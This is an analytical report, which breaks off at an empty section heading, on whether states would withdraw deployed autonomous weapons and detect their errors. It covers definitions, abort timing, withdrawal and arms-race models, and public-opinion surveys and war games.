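# Withdrawing deployed autonomous weapons and detecting their errors in action

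## What it means to stop a deployed weapon and to catch its errors

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated them. Armed forces have used simple kinds for decades. More recently they have added drones that recognise targets with onboard cameras, and software that proposes targets to officers. These systems raise the questions of whether a state will stop using such a system once its rivals have something similar, and whether anyone can notice the system's mistakes early enough to prevent harm.

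The questions depend on each other. A government can withdraw a weapon because of its errors only if it learns of them, so poor detection keeps faulty systems in service even where nobody fears a rival. And where a mistake unfolds too fast for anyone to interrupt, the main protection left is to restrict the weapon or stop using it, a decision that competition with a rival makes harder.

### Autonomous weapons and decision support

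The definition above follows the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, and the weapon strikes when the readings match a "target profile", a general description of a type of target. This does not require artificial intelligence. A land mine meets the definition, and arguably so does the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition (a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to hit) that has targeted radar transmitters since about 1990. The ICRC's standing position is that the user does not choose, or even know, which target the weapon will strike, or precisely when and where.

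A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets while a person orders the attack. The ICRC excludes such software from its definition of autonomous weapons. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists the American Project Maven and the Israeli Lavender among deployed systems of this kind. In Israel's account of its data tools, summarised by Outlook India (2026), human analysts identify targets, authorised officers approve them and commanders decide whether to strike.

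A second vocabulary describes where the person stands. Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, gives short definitions. With a human in the loop, a person must approve the use of lethal force. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene after activation. Fielded weapons of all three kinds exist:

- In the loop: early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition whose operator flew it and let go only for the final dive.
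- On the loop: the close-in guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. They fire by themselves, and a supervisor can cancel or suspend the attack.
- Out of the loop: the V2U, a Russian loitering munition in use since February 2025, which by Ukrainian intelligence's account can find, choose and attack a target with no operator involved.

The first and third examples come from Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 essay that matches the loop terms to the Pentagon's official categories. "In the loop" corresponds roughly to "semi-autonomous" weapons, which engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. "On the loop" is closest to "operator-supervised" weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs American practice, requires that the design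 of operator-supervised weapons let operators end an engagement (one attack on one target) "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A stop button alone does not meet this requirement if the operator has no time to press it.

### Why the boundaries are disputed

Part of the trouble is that autonomy can be a setting. Anduril, an American manufacturer, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, while its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final call on each target. The same airframe is an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon depending on its software and orders. Simmons-Edler and colleagues make the same point about loitering munitions that switch between human-authorised and machine-executed modes during a mission. A state could therefore "give up" an autonomous weapon by changing its mode, keep every unit in its depots, and change the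 mode back overnight, and a rival would have little means of checking.

Disputes over past use arise for the same reason. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data connection to their operators. Some analysts concluded that the drones had chosen their own targets. The manufacturer disputes this, and the outward evidence (a drone, a hit, no radio link) fits either account.

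Governments also have an interest in how autonomous weapons are defined, because the wording decides which existing arsenals a future agreement would cover. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes two disputes among diplomats. China, Israel, Russia and the United States want to keep the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons, while most states want to drop it because it could exempt systems that injure people or destroy objects. India, Japan and Singapore want the definition to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, warning that without "identify" it might include ordinary guided missiles. New Zealand, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and others answer that selecting already includes identifying. The disputes will continue, since states in Geneva agreed in November 2026 to spend two more years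 on an instrument whose legal status they left open (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026).

There is also disagreement about what makes these systems risky. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would apply special oversight to any system that needs machine learning to function and that contributes to decisions or advice about lethal force. Their test covers Lavender, which the ICRC's definition excludes, but not the Harpy, whose simple tracking they regard as predictable. Including decision-support systems like Lavender is more useful for studying withdrawal and error detection, because a wrong target list can kill people as surely as a wrong target lock, and a state can switch off either kind of system. But the two kinds fail at different points, and with decision support the chance to catch the error comes before a person gives the order.

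### Five ways to stop

"Switching off" a weapon can mean at least five things. The times in this table are rough orders of magnitude for orientation, not measurements.

| Act | What stops | Who decides | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort | One engagement already under way | The supervisor, or the weapon's own software | Seconds |
| Deactivation | One weapon or group of weapons during an operation | The operator or local commander | Seconds to minutes |
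| Suspension | Use of a type of system, or of one of its modes, for a time | A senior commander or the defence ministry | Hours to weeks |
| Withdrawal | Service of a type of system altogether | The head of the service, the minister, at times the head of government | Months to years |
| Renunciation | The state's freedom to use a type of weapon again | The government, by public pledge or treaty, often with parliament's consent | Years to decades |

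People confuse aborting an attack with suspending, withdrawing or renouncing a weapon, but each of these acts does little of what the others do. An abort saves the people under one drone but leaves the same fault in every other drone of that type. A suspension protects against the next attack but comes too late for the current one. Withdrawal removes the weapon from the depots but leaves the state free to buy a successor. Only renunciation limits future governments, and the state still needs some way to convince its rivals that it has renounced the weapon.

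Aborting an attack and suspending a type of weapon also require different knowledge. To abort, a supervisor needs to suspect that this attack is wrong. A suspension requires someone far from the scene to hear of the mistake, attribute it to the system rather than its crew, and believe that it will recur, and the type stays in use until then. Suppose, for illustration, that an army makes 20 attacks a day with a system that picks a wrong target once in 50 attacks, and that suspending it takes five days. In that time the army makes 100 more attacks, about two of them on wrong targets.

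Repair is an alternative to all the slower ways of stopping a weapon. Before an autonomous weapon that needs senior review enters service, the American directive requires evidence that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A ministry that learns of a fault will therefore often have an easier option than withdrawal, and may keep the system running while engineers prepare the correction.

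Not every stop follows from an error. Creutz recounts that in early 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the products of Anthropic, an American AI company, after it had refused to let its technology be used for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The order shows that a head of government can end the use of a software product by decree. It is poor evidence about whether a state would give up a capability, because the government in this dispute wanted fewer limits on use.

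### Kinds of error

The American directive defines an "unintended engagement" as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, including unacceptable levels of incidental damage. Measuring errors against intention is especially difficult with autonomous weapons. A user who has approved only a general target profile and an area has no specific target in mind, so a supervisor has nothing specific to compare the machine's choice with. Outsiders have even more trouble telling an error from an intended attack. In a case like the drone strike that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, either one could leave much the same wreckage.

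The simplest error is misidentification, in which the system gives a real object the wrong label. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a model that learned to recognise vehicles in forests and mislabels them in a desert. Engineers call the desert images out-of-distribution input, meaning sensor data unlike the data on which the system was trained or tested. Performance can drop sharply on such input, even when the change looks irrelevant to a person. The system may give no outward sign of trouble, so someone has to check the object using another source.

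A faulty sensor or a coding mistake can also make a system report a target that does not exist. The natural check is a second, independent sensor, provided it does not share the fault.

A target identification can be correct when it is made but out of date by the time the weapon arrives. Just Security describes a swarm of drones sent against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, which raises the question of whether the swarm should search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. A vehicle moving at 30 km/h covers 10 km in 20 minutes, so the search area soon becomes large and includes vehicles that nobody approved as targets. Civilians may also have entered it. Errors of this kind are in principle the easiest to catch, because the system can record the age of its data and block any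 action based on data older than a set limit, though someone must still choose that limit.

Deception differs from other sources of error because an enemy is trying to cause the mistake. Decoys, false signals and intrusion into software can lead a system that functions as designed to the wrong target. The ICRC concludes that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime, when these pressures are weaker. Good trial results are therefore weak evidence about errors under attack, unless the testers simulated a capable enemy.

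Finally, systems that work correctly alone can go wrong together. Simmons-Edler and colleagues raise a scenario in which an automated border patrol mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. If the other side also uses an automated system, that system may treat the return fire as an attack, though neither has malfunctioned by its own rules. Testing each system separately will miss this error, and nobody can test the two together when one belongs to an enemy.

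### The time available to intervene

Noticing an error is of no use to the people at the target unless the correction arrives in time. For an attack under way, the condition is:

time to notice + time to judge + time to send the order + time for the weapon to respond < time left before impact

The intervention window is the time from the first sign of the error to the last moment when anyone can stop the effect. It closes somewhat before impact, because the weapon needs time to turn away or disarm itself.

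In an illustrative case, a drone 600 m from its target and flying at 30 m/s will hit it in 20 seconds. The supervisor needs 6 seconds to notice that something is wrong and 8 to judge that it is an error. The order then takes 1 second to send, and the drone needs 3 seconds to break off. The abort takes 18 seconds in total, so it succeeds with 2 seconds to spare. Allowing for the 3 seconds the drone needs, the intervention window, within which the order had to arrive, was 17 seconds long, and the order arrived after 15.

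Small changes can make the abort fail. If the supervisor is busy with another drone for the first 5 seconds, the chain takes 23 seconds, which is too long. If the first sign appears at 450 m instead of 600 m, only 15 seconds remain, and if it appears at 600 m but the speed is 60 m/s, only 10 remain. Both are less than the 18 seconds the chain needs. At 30 m/s, the sign must appear at least 540 m out for the chain to finish in time.

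A supervisor could shorten the chain by aborting at the first doubt. Aborting an attack on a parked vehicle may only mean a missed opportunity, but needlessly aborting a gun's defense of a ship against a missile can mean losing the ship. The American directive states that reducing failures does not mean avoiding all risk by never engaging targets. The time a supervisor takes to judge is therefore the hardest part of the chain to shorten, because it helps prevent needless aborts.

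If the radio link is cut, no order can reach the drone. The time to send one then has no upper limit, so the condition fails at 600 m, at 6 km and at any other distance, however alert the supervisor is. If the drone's pictures travel over the same link, the supervisor can no longer see that something is wrong either.

Losing contact with a deployed weapon is common in war. Jamming is one of the main reasons for giving drones autonomy, and the V2U can operate where radio control is impossible. Even the Switchblade 600, which has a human in the loop, could keep pursuing a selected target after losing its connection, when the person who had approved the target could no longer call the weapon back. Labels such as "human in the loop" describe who authorises an attack, without guaranteeing that anyone can abort it.

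Some safeguards can be built into the weapon itself. The American directive requires systems that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area to end it or ask the operator for further input. Without a link, the system can only end the engagement. A runtime monitor, software that checks a system while it operates and triggers a warning or a safe fallback, can detect and assess errors in the operator's place without a radio link. If designers made every weapon abandon its attack when the link failed, an enemy with a jammer could defeat every attack, which would remove the military reason for the autonomy.

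Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that the whole process should be slowed to human speed where necessary, and that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control during use. A weapon built to fight beyond the reach of its operators cannot meet that standard. Armed forces that accept such weapons must rely on limits they set before launch and on suspending later launches if something goes wrong. To suspend launches they need evidence of the error, but a drone that lost its link before impact may never have sent any.

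## Models, surveys and war games of competitive pressure

An army that knows of an error in a weapon must decide whether to stop using it while its rival keeps a similar one. Researchers can't run experiments on real states to study that decision, so they have built simplified models of competition, surveyed the public and officers about what they would accept, and had people play out crises in war games. A small model is useful before turning to the survey data because it distinguishes the quantities that surveys would have to measure.

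### A game of keeping and withdrawing

The political scientist Robert Jervis used two-player games in a 1978 article on the security dilemma, the situation in which steps that make one state safer make another less safe. The game below is an illustration in that tradition, with invented numbers. Two states field the same type of autonomous weapon, and each decides whether to keep it or withdraw it. The decision turns on three quantities:

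- a: the cost of accidents to a state that keeps the weapon
- b: the gain to a state from being the only one that has it
- d: the loss to a state from being the only one without it

If both states withdraw the weapon, each gets 0. If both keep it, the military advantages cancel and each gets −a. If only one keeps it, that state gets b − a and the other gets −d.

Suppose a state expects its rival to withdraw. Keeping the weapon then yields b − a and withdrawing yields 0, so the state keeps it whenever a is smaller than b. If it expects the rival to keep the weapon, it compares −a with −d and keeps its own whenever a is smaller than d. With b = 5 and d = 6, the results are:

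| Accident cost a | Both keep | One state keeps it alone | One state is alone without it | Both withdraw | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3 | 2 | −6 | 0 | Both keep |
| 5.5 | −5.5 | −0.5 | −6 | 0 | Each withdraws only if the other does |
| 7 | −7 | −2 | −6 | 0 | Each withdraws regardless of the other |

At an accident cost of 3, both states keep the weapon and get −3, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if neither had it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026) quotes the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, using the same term for the position of governments that are considering limits on military AI. The article describes a summit in Spain in February 2026, where fewer than half of the countries present signed a non-binding commitment to human oversight, risk assessment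 and testing. The United States and China both declined. Their refusal fits a prisoner's dilemma, but a government that thought accidents trivial would have refused too, so we cannot infer the accident cost from it.

At 5.5, no state wants to keep the weapon alone, and no state wants to be alone without it. What each does depends on what it expects of the other. If p is the probability that a state assigns to its rival's withdrawal, the state does better by withdrawing when

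a > p × b + (1 − p) × d.

With these numbers the right-hand side is 6 − p, so the state withdraws if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Inspection can change the outcome by changing the state's estimate of that probability. The parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 could count each other's battleships, but a rival's software settings are much harder to check, and a state that cannot check them may never get its estimate above one half.

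At 7, each state withdraws whatever its rival does, because the weapon costs more than it is worth even to a state that faces it. Landmines may be an example, since many states gave them up although some of their rivals did not. (A further case appears if b is larger than d. With an accident cost between the two, exactly one state keeps the weapon, because having it alone is worth the accidents and matching a rival is not.)

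A state's decision to withdraw the weapon depends heavily on how much it fears being without it. If d rises from 6 to 20, as it might for a government that expected to lose a war and not just a few battles, an accident cost of 7 is no longer enough to make the state withdraw whatever its rival does. To withdraw, it now has to be about 87% sure that the rival will too. A state could therefore keep using a weapon in a war for survival after accidents that would have led it to withdraw the weapon in peacetime.

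The ease of changing modes makes withdrawal hard to verify, but it also means that a state gives up less by withdrawing. A state that can switch the autonomous mode back on overnight would not be without it for long, so d should be small. The rival's gain b from sole possession is small for the same reason. It should therefore be easier to get a state to suspend a mode than to scrap a weapon, but a suspension should reassure other states less.

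### Harm that falls on others

So far, states in the game have counted all the harm their accidents do. Suppose instead that a state counts only the share that falls on itself. If the total harm is 7 and the share is 0.4, the state counts a harm of 2.8. That is below both b and d, so the state is again under full pressure to keep the weapon. It would have to count at least 71% of the harm to withdraw even together with its rival, and at least 86% to withdraw alone.

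This implies that armed forces would restrict a weapon sooner after friendly fire, such as the Patriot air-defence missiles' downing of allied aircraft in 2003, than after comparable civilian deaths in another country. When a weapon kills the soldiers of the state that uses it, that state bears nearly all the harm. When it kills civilians abroad, the state suffers through protests, lost allies, court cases or new recruits for the enemy, which may add up to much less than the harm done. A state that fights on its own territory is a partial exception, since the civilians under its drones are its own citizens, but it often also has the most to lose from giving up the weapon.

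Poor detection also favours keeping the weapon. If commanders learn of only half of the accidents, 7 units of harm look like 3.5. Soldiers who come under fire from their own side usually report it, and their army has strong reasons to investigate. Foreign civilians may have nobody to report to. Suppose an army bears all the harm from its friendly fire and hears of 90% of it, but bears only 40% of the harm to foreign civilians and hears of half. If the real harm is 7 units in each case, the army acts on 6.3 units after friendly fire and 1.4 after civilian deaths. With b = 5 and d = 6, it withdraws the weapon after the friendly fire but keeps it after the civilian deaths. This can happen even when officers care about civilians, if they are badly informed and don't answer to the people harmed.

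In this game, repairing a weapon to make it safer can leave both states worse off. Suppose two states have both withdrawn a weapon with an accident loss of 7, so each is at 0. Engineers then reduce the loss to 4. Each state is now better off keeping the weapon whatever the other does, so both bring it back and end up at −4. This result assumes that the weapon's advantages cancel out when both states have it. If the weapon also saved lives on both sides, for instance by replacing soldiers, the repair could still be worthwhile.

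### Racing to the Precipice

In the withdrawal game, accidents are a fixed property of the weapon. In practice, developers choose how much care to take, and competition may lead them to take less. The best-known model of that choice is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford, 2013). It describes teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, and the paper suggests that it also applies to other technological races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

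Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ. Each chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins and succeeds, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

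Suppose there are two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, neither team knows its own capability or the other's, and both have chosen the same safety s. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning is worth s more to it than losing, so it gains 0.01 × s. But the cut also adds a 0.01 chance of disaster in the half of cases in which it would have won anyway, an expected loss of 0.005. The gain exceeds the loss as long as s is above 0.5, so both teams keep cutting until s falls to 0.5, where the probability of disaster is 50%.

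In general, safety settles at μ/(e × n), capped at 1, where e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams. With five teams in the same race, each would have won only a fifth of the time, so each has less to lose by cutting precautions. Safety falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. With two teams, halving the enmity brings the risk to zero. A larger μ, which means wider differences in skill, also raises safety because a small cut in precautions then seldom changes who wins.

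More surprising is the effect of information. These are the probabilities of disaster that the paper's formulas give for a few cases:

| Teams | Weight of capability μ | Enmity e | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

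Risk is lowest in every case when teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk if it is weak, to compensate. When every team knows all the capabilities, the strongest always wins, but it takes fewer precautions the closer the runner-up is. If its lead is at least e, it takes every precaution. With two teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, a quarter of races have a lead that large and carry no risk, so the 42% risk comes from the closer races. Whether private or public knowledge is riskier depends on the enmity, as the middle rows show.

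Adding teams nearly always increases the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, at μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team seldom beats four others.

### What changes once the weapons are in the field

Several of these assumptions fail for weapons that armed forces already use, and they do not all fail in the same direction.

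In the model, one team wins the race to build the first AI, and only that team's precautions affect the outcome. When two armies already have loitering munitions, the advantage shifts between them with each new version, and every army's precautions matter. This makes fielded weapons more dangerous than the model would suggest. They are also more dangerous because their errors may not harm everyone equally, as a disaster does in the model. Teams in the model skimp on safety even though they would suffer the full harm of a failure, and an army whose errors fall mostly on foreigners has less reason to be careful.

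The race model's treatment of time has the opposite effect. Teams in the model choose their level of safety once and cannot learn. Most weapon errors are smaller and more frequent than the model's single catastrophe, so an army can change its settings after the first few if it hears of them. The model also has no equivalent of suspending a weapon.

The result on information needs the most revision. Armstrong and colleagues consider knowledge of capabilities, and their warning about it may well carry over, because an army that sees a rival's swarm catching up with its own has a reason to shorten testing. But a government deciding on withdrawal needs to know whether its rival has withdrawn. In the withdrawal game at an accident cost of 5.5, two states that each put the chance of the other's withdrawal at 40% both keep the weapon. If inspectors raise that estimate to 60%, both give it up. It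 also helps a state to know about its own accidents. So secrecy could reduce risk when it covers capabilities, but it increases risk when it covers restraint and accidents. But a state can hardly prove that its drones lack an autonomous mode without showing an inspector what the drones can do.

The most important assumption in the dispute over arms races is that safety always slows competitors down. For weapons, however, much of safety is also performance. A drone that attacks a burnt-out truck is wasted, and one that attacks its own side's infantry helps the enemy.

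### The dispute over the term "arms race"

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, warn that the world is drifting into an arms race in autonomous weapons. They point to the Pentagon's Replicator programme, which aimed to deploy thousands of uncrewed vehicles within 18 to 24 months, and to Chinese and Russian targets for starting large-scale automation of their forces between 2028 and 2030. They mainly argue that a government that sends machines loses fewer soldiers, meets less opposition at home and can start or escalate a war more easily, and that this danger grows as the weapons improve, even if civilian casualties fall. In the withdrawal game, the soldiers' lives belong in b and d, and they may be the largest part of both.

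Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, two American defence scholars, have long objected to the term "arms race" for AI. Strictly, an arms race is an abnormally fast build-up of forces or spending by states reacting to one another, and Scharre argued in 2021 that military spending on AI did not fit that description. Both also stress that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile, so a state can adopt it widely without adding any weapons. Scharre still worried that states afraid of falling behind would cut their testing short, which is close to what Armstrong and colleagues model.

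Sceptics of the arms-race view add that commanders do not want weapons they cannot rely on, and will reject them in their own interest. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) weigh this against the pressure to deploy. They find it plausible but highly conditional that wars outside the great powers would lead combatants to field AI systems that nobody can adequately control. It depends on how much performance is lost by making the systems safe, and on whether that loss outweighs the armed forces' preference for reliable and predictable systems.

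In the game, that condition means that a commander who prefers reliable weapons has a high accident cost. If that cost exceeds both b and d, the sceptics are right and each side drops the bad weapon without a treaty. But the argument covers only accidents that the commander knows about and minds. He will consider a weapon unreliable if it misses the enemy or hits friendly troops. He may still consider a targeting system reliable if it finds most of the enemy's vehicles but also marks some civilian ones, because those mistakes don't harm his own side. The argument is also weaker for a side that is losing the war, because d grows.

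The label matters less than the dispute over it suggests, because whether spending has grown abnormally fast is a question about acquiring weapons. Two states with flat budgets can be trapped into keeping a weapon if each would lose more by being without it than by tolerating its accidents. Two states could also race hard to build a weapon and then both drop it after a bad first year.

There is little evidence on what armed forces prefer. For *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2020), a study by the American research organisation RAND, researchers interviewed experts in 2017 and 2018. They asked ten of them whether they had heard of systems that the United States had not developed because of a perceived risk. Three had, six had not but could imagine it, and one did not know. This gives the sceptics some support, though the sample is very small.

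Experts on Russia told Morgan and colleagues that they doubted Moscow would take the human out of the loop entirely, and one thought it did not trust its own technology enough. Morgan and colleagues expected this reluctance to vanish if Moscow saw a threat to its existence on or near its territory. Russia has since fielded the V2U, which reportedly needs no operator. This is consistent with what the game predicts when war makes it more harmful to be without a weapon. But Ukrainian jamming could explain it equally well, as could better image recognition, which reduces the expected harm from accidents.

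Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers at the American army and naval war colleges in October 2023. Each officer read a scenario whose features varied at random, so that Lushenko could separate their effects. Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify* describes nine varied attributes, covering how the armed forces would use an AI-enhanced technology, for what outcomes and with what oversight. The Brookings Institution's edition of *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports that officers' trust in such machines depended on their technical specifications, their perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight. The scenario was a war with a near-peer adversary, where competitive pressure should be strong, yet the officers on the whole still questioned the merits of working with machines. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) extends the approach to AI that supports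 decisions at the strategic level.

These results fit the claim that professionals care about reliability. They are weaker evidence that professionals would refuse an unreliable weapon, because officers can support adopting a technology they do not trust. Students at a war college are also a select group, and none of them had to hand back a system that a unit in combat was already using.

### Whether a rival's weapons change public opinion

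Democratic governments decide on weapons under some public scrutiny, so researchers have repeatedly asked whether people who dislike autonomous weapons will accept them once a rival has them.

Charli Carpenter, an American political scientist, asked 1,000 Americans in 2013 how they felt about the trend towards completely autonomous weapons in war. Morgan and colleagues report that 55% opposed it, and that opposition reached 73% among respondents then serving in the military. Horowitz followed in 2016 with an experiment on 1,043 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Some answered a plain question, and others first read a scenario. Fear that other countries or armed groups were developing the weapons made respondents significantly more supportive, as did the belief that the weapons were needed to protect American troops.

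In *how not to measure the public conscience* (2016), an article on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter objected that Horowitz had tested only reasons to support autonomous weapons. His scenarios described weapons that protected troops and worked effectively, but none that killed civilians or malfunctioned. She thought the plain question was more informative, to which 48% of his respondents said they opposed the weapons and 38% said they supported them. She also noted that half remained opposed even when the scenario made the weapons necessary and effective.

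Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, replied that he had never claimed to measure the public's conscience. He wanted to know how politicians' arguments change public opinion, and people who know little about a subject form their views largely from such arguments. Some of his respondents had also read that autonomous weapons were no more effective than other weapons. He conceded that he had not tested a scenario in which they were less effective, which he expected would increase opposition.

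Both make a valid point about withdrawal. A government that wanted to keep a faulty weapon would surely talk about the rival, so answers from people who have been told about the rival are more realistic than answers to a question that doesn't mention it. But the debate would begin with an accident, and the experiment didn't include one.

Later surveys measured how a rival's use of autonomous weapons affects people's acceptance of them. The clearest comparison comes from Morgan and colleagues, who also used Mechanical Turk and analysed 1,586 responses. They asked whether the American military could ethically use autonomous weapons when an enemy was winning a battle. If the enemy had no such weapons, 40% agreed and 36% disagreed. If the enemy was using them, 67% agreed and 13% disagreed. The average on the five-point scale rose from 3.05 to 3.82, or roughly 0.6 standard deviations, a substantial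 effect for a one-word change in the question. Acceptance rose by about 0.8 points among Democrats and independents and by 0.6 among Republicans, mostly because Republicans were more accepting to begin with.

The same people answered both questions, so they could see what the researchers were comparing and may have felt that fairness called for a different answer. The sample also had a higher proportion of men, Democrats and graduates than the country as a whole.

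A more recent Gallup poll shows a smaller shift. It found that 39% of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48% opposed it (Vigers and Lall, *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*). When asked to suppose that other nations had developed them first, 53% supported it and 32% remained opposed. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) says this echoes how American defence officials talk about competition with China. Horowitz made a stronger claim in the student newspaper The Colgate Maroon-News (*Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*) than Gallup's results support, saying that moral qualms "go away" once adversaries have the technology.

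People still support joint restraint when a rival might have autonomous weapons. In Morgan and colleagues' survey, 53% wanted the United States to work with other countries to ban the weapons and 22% did not, although most of the sample would accept their use against an enemy who had them. In a University of Maryland survey, respondents considered arguments for and against a treaty, including that abstaining could give the upper hand to enemies who use such weapons. Afterwards, 74% favoured a treaty enforced by an international agency, down from 81% in 2024. Someone who would prefer that nobody had the weapons, but would not want to be the only one without them, could consistently give all these answers. A state in the withdrawal game has the same preferences when its accident cost is below 6.

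The surveys cannot show whether that cost is below or above 5, that is, whether people would want their own country to keep the weapon after the rival had really given it up. That determines whether a verified agreement would hold by itself or would need punishment for cheats.

### Opinion outside the United States, and opinion about risk

Most of these respondents were American. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan, Finland and Germany, in January 2026. They asked about six military uses of AI that differed in lethality and human control. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. Across all six uses, the strongest predictor of support was the belief that AI in general is beneficial, followed by a hawkish view of foreign policy. Principled opposition to machines that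 kill mattered mainly for the fully autonomous use.

In Jungherr and colleagues' survey, people in Europe who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI. Respondents who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive, contrary to the researchers' expectation. The researchers suggest that some people may see a dangerous technology as one their country must have. If so, publicizing the dangers of autonomous weapons could increase support for keeping them. But these are correlations from a single survey, and people who distrust Russia differ from others in many ways.

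An experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China suggests the opposite about risk. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises the work of Ondřej Rosendorf and colleagues, who varied what respondents read about the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about the risk influenced support in similar ways in all four countries, and the identity of the enemy made no significant difference. Because the researchers assigned the information at random, the experiment is better evidence of how accidents affect opinion than the correlation in the nine-country survey. The two results may both be true, since the experiment concerned the risk of a specific error and Jungherr and colleagues asked about the risks of AI in general.

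The type of enemy in that experiment is also distinct from whether the enemy has the weapon. A proper test of competitive pressure would vary, in the same experiment, whether an accident occurs and whether a rival has the weapon. It could then show how large an accident has to be to cancel the 14 points of additional support in Gallup's poll or the 27 points in Morgan and colleagues' survey.

Decision-support systems face much less resistance than autonomous weapons. In Morgan and colleagues' survey, 87% accepted a computer program that analyses data to locate enemy targets and only 6% objected, while 70% rejected an autonomous missile that attacked without human authorisation. A government that kept using such a program after a wrong strike would probably face less opposition from voters than one that kept using such a missile. The survey predates the wars in which target-proposing software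 became widely known, so opinions may have changed.

### War games and the limits of hypothetical choices

Surveys record one answer at a time, so they cannot show how two sides react to each other. Morgan and colleagues inferred from their results that a war between two sides with autonomous weapons would be prone to escalate, because each side could so easily switch its semi-autonomous weapons to full autonomy. This prediction concerns a sequence of moves, which opposing players in a war game can at least act out.

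In a war game that RAND researchers led by Yuna Huh Wong published in 2020, human players commanded forces that included autonomous systems. They set the systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve, and the machines' speed led to escalation the players had not intended. This signaling complicates the withdrawal game. If switching to full autonomy shows determination, switching back during a crisis may look like weakness, and the loss d includes a loss of face as well as of firepower. A commander with good evidence of errors could still prefer to wait until the crisis is over.

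A single war game can show that a chain of events is possible, and its participants can often explain why they acted as they did, but it can't measure how much machine speed contributed to the outcome. That would require running the same crisis many times with teams randomly assigned to fast or slow systems, so that a few unusually cautious or aggressive players don't decide the result. Repeating the game this often is difficult because expert players are scarce.

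Participants in war games and surveys don't face the consequences of their choices. A respondent deciding whether to accept autonomous weapons against an enemy who has them risks neither losing a relative to a wrong target nor losing a town by rejecting the weapons. Players know the war isn't real, which may make them bolder than real commanders. The bias could also run the other way, since survey respondents can express scruples without having to act on them.

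Hypothetical survey questions also give respondents information that governments lack. A question can state as fact that the enemy is using autonomous weapons, but analysts still disagree about whether the Kargu-2 drones in Libya chose their own targets. When the facts are that unclear, officials who want to keep a weapon can describe the rival's arsenal in whatever way suits them. If Horowitz is right that elites shape opinion on such matters, a government can create some of the public support it needs for matching a rival.

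Finally, Gallup asked about developing weapons, and Morgan and colleagues asked about using them, but neither asked about withdrawing a weapon that soldiers already have and rely on. By then the state has paid for it, units have trained with it, and a manufacturer and a branch of the armed forces have an interest in keeping it. For these reasons, a state could keep a weapon in service even without a rival, and anyone using a model that includes only accidents and military advantage would wrongly attribute that decision to competition.

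## Earlier arms races and weapons that were given up

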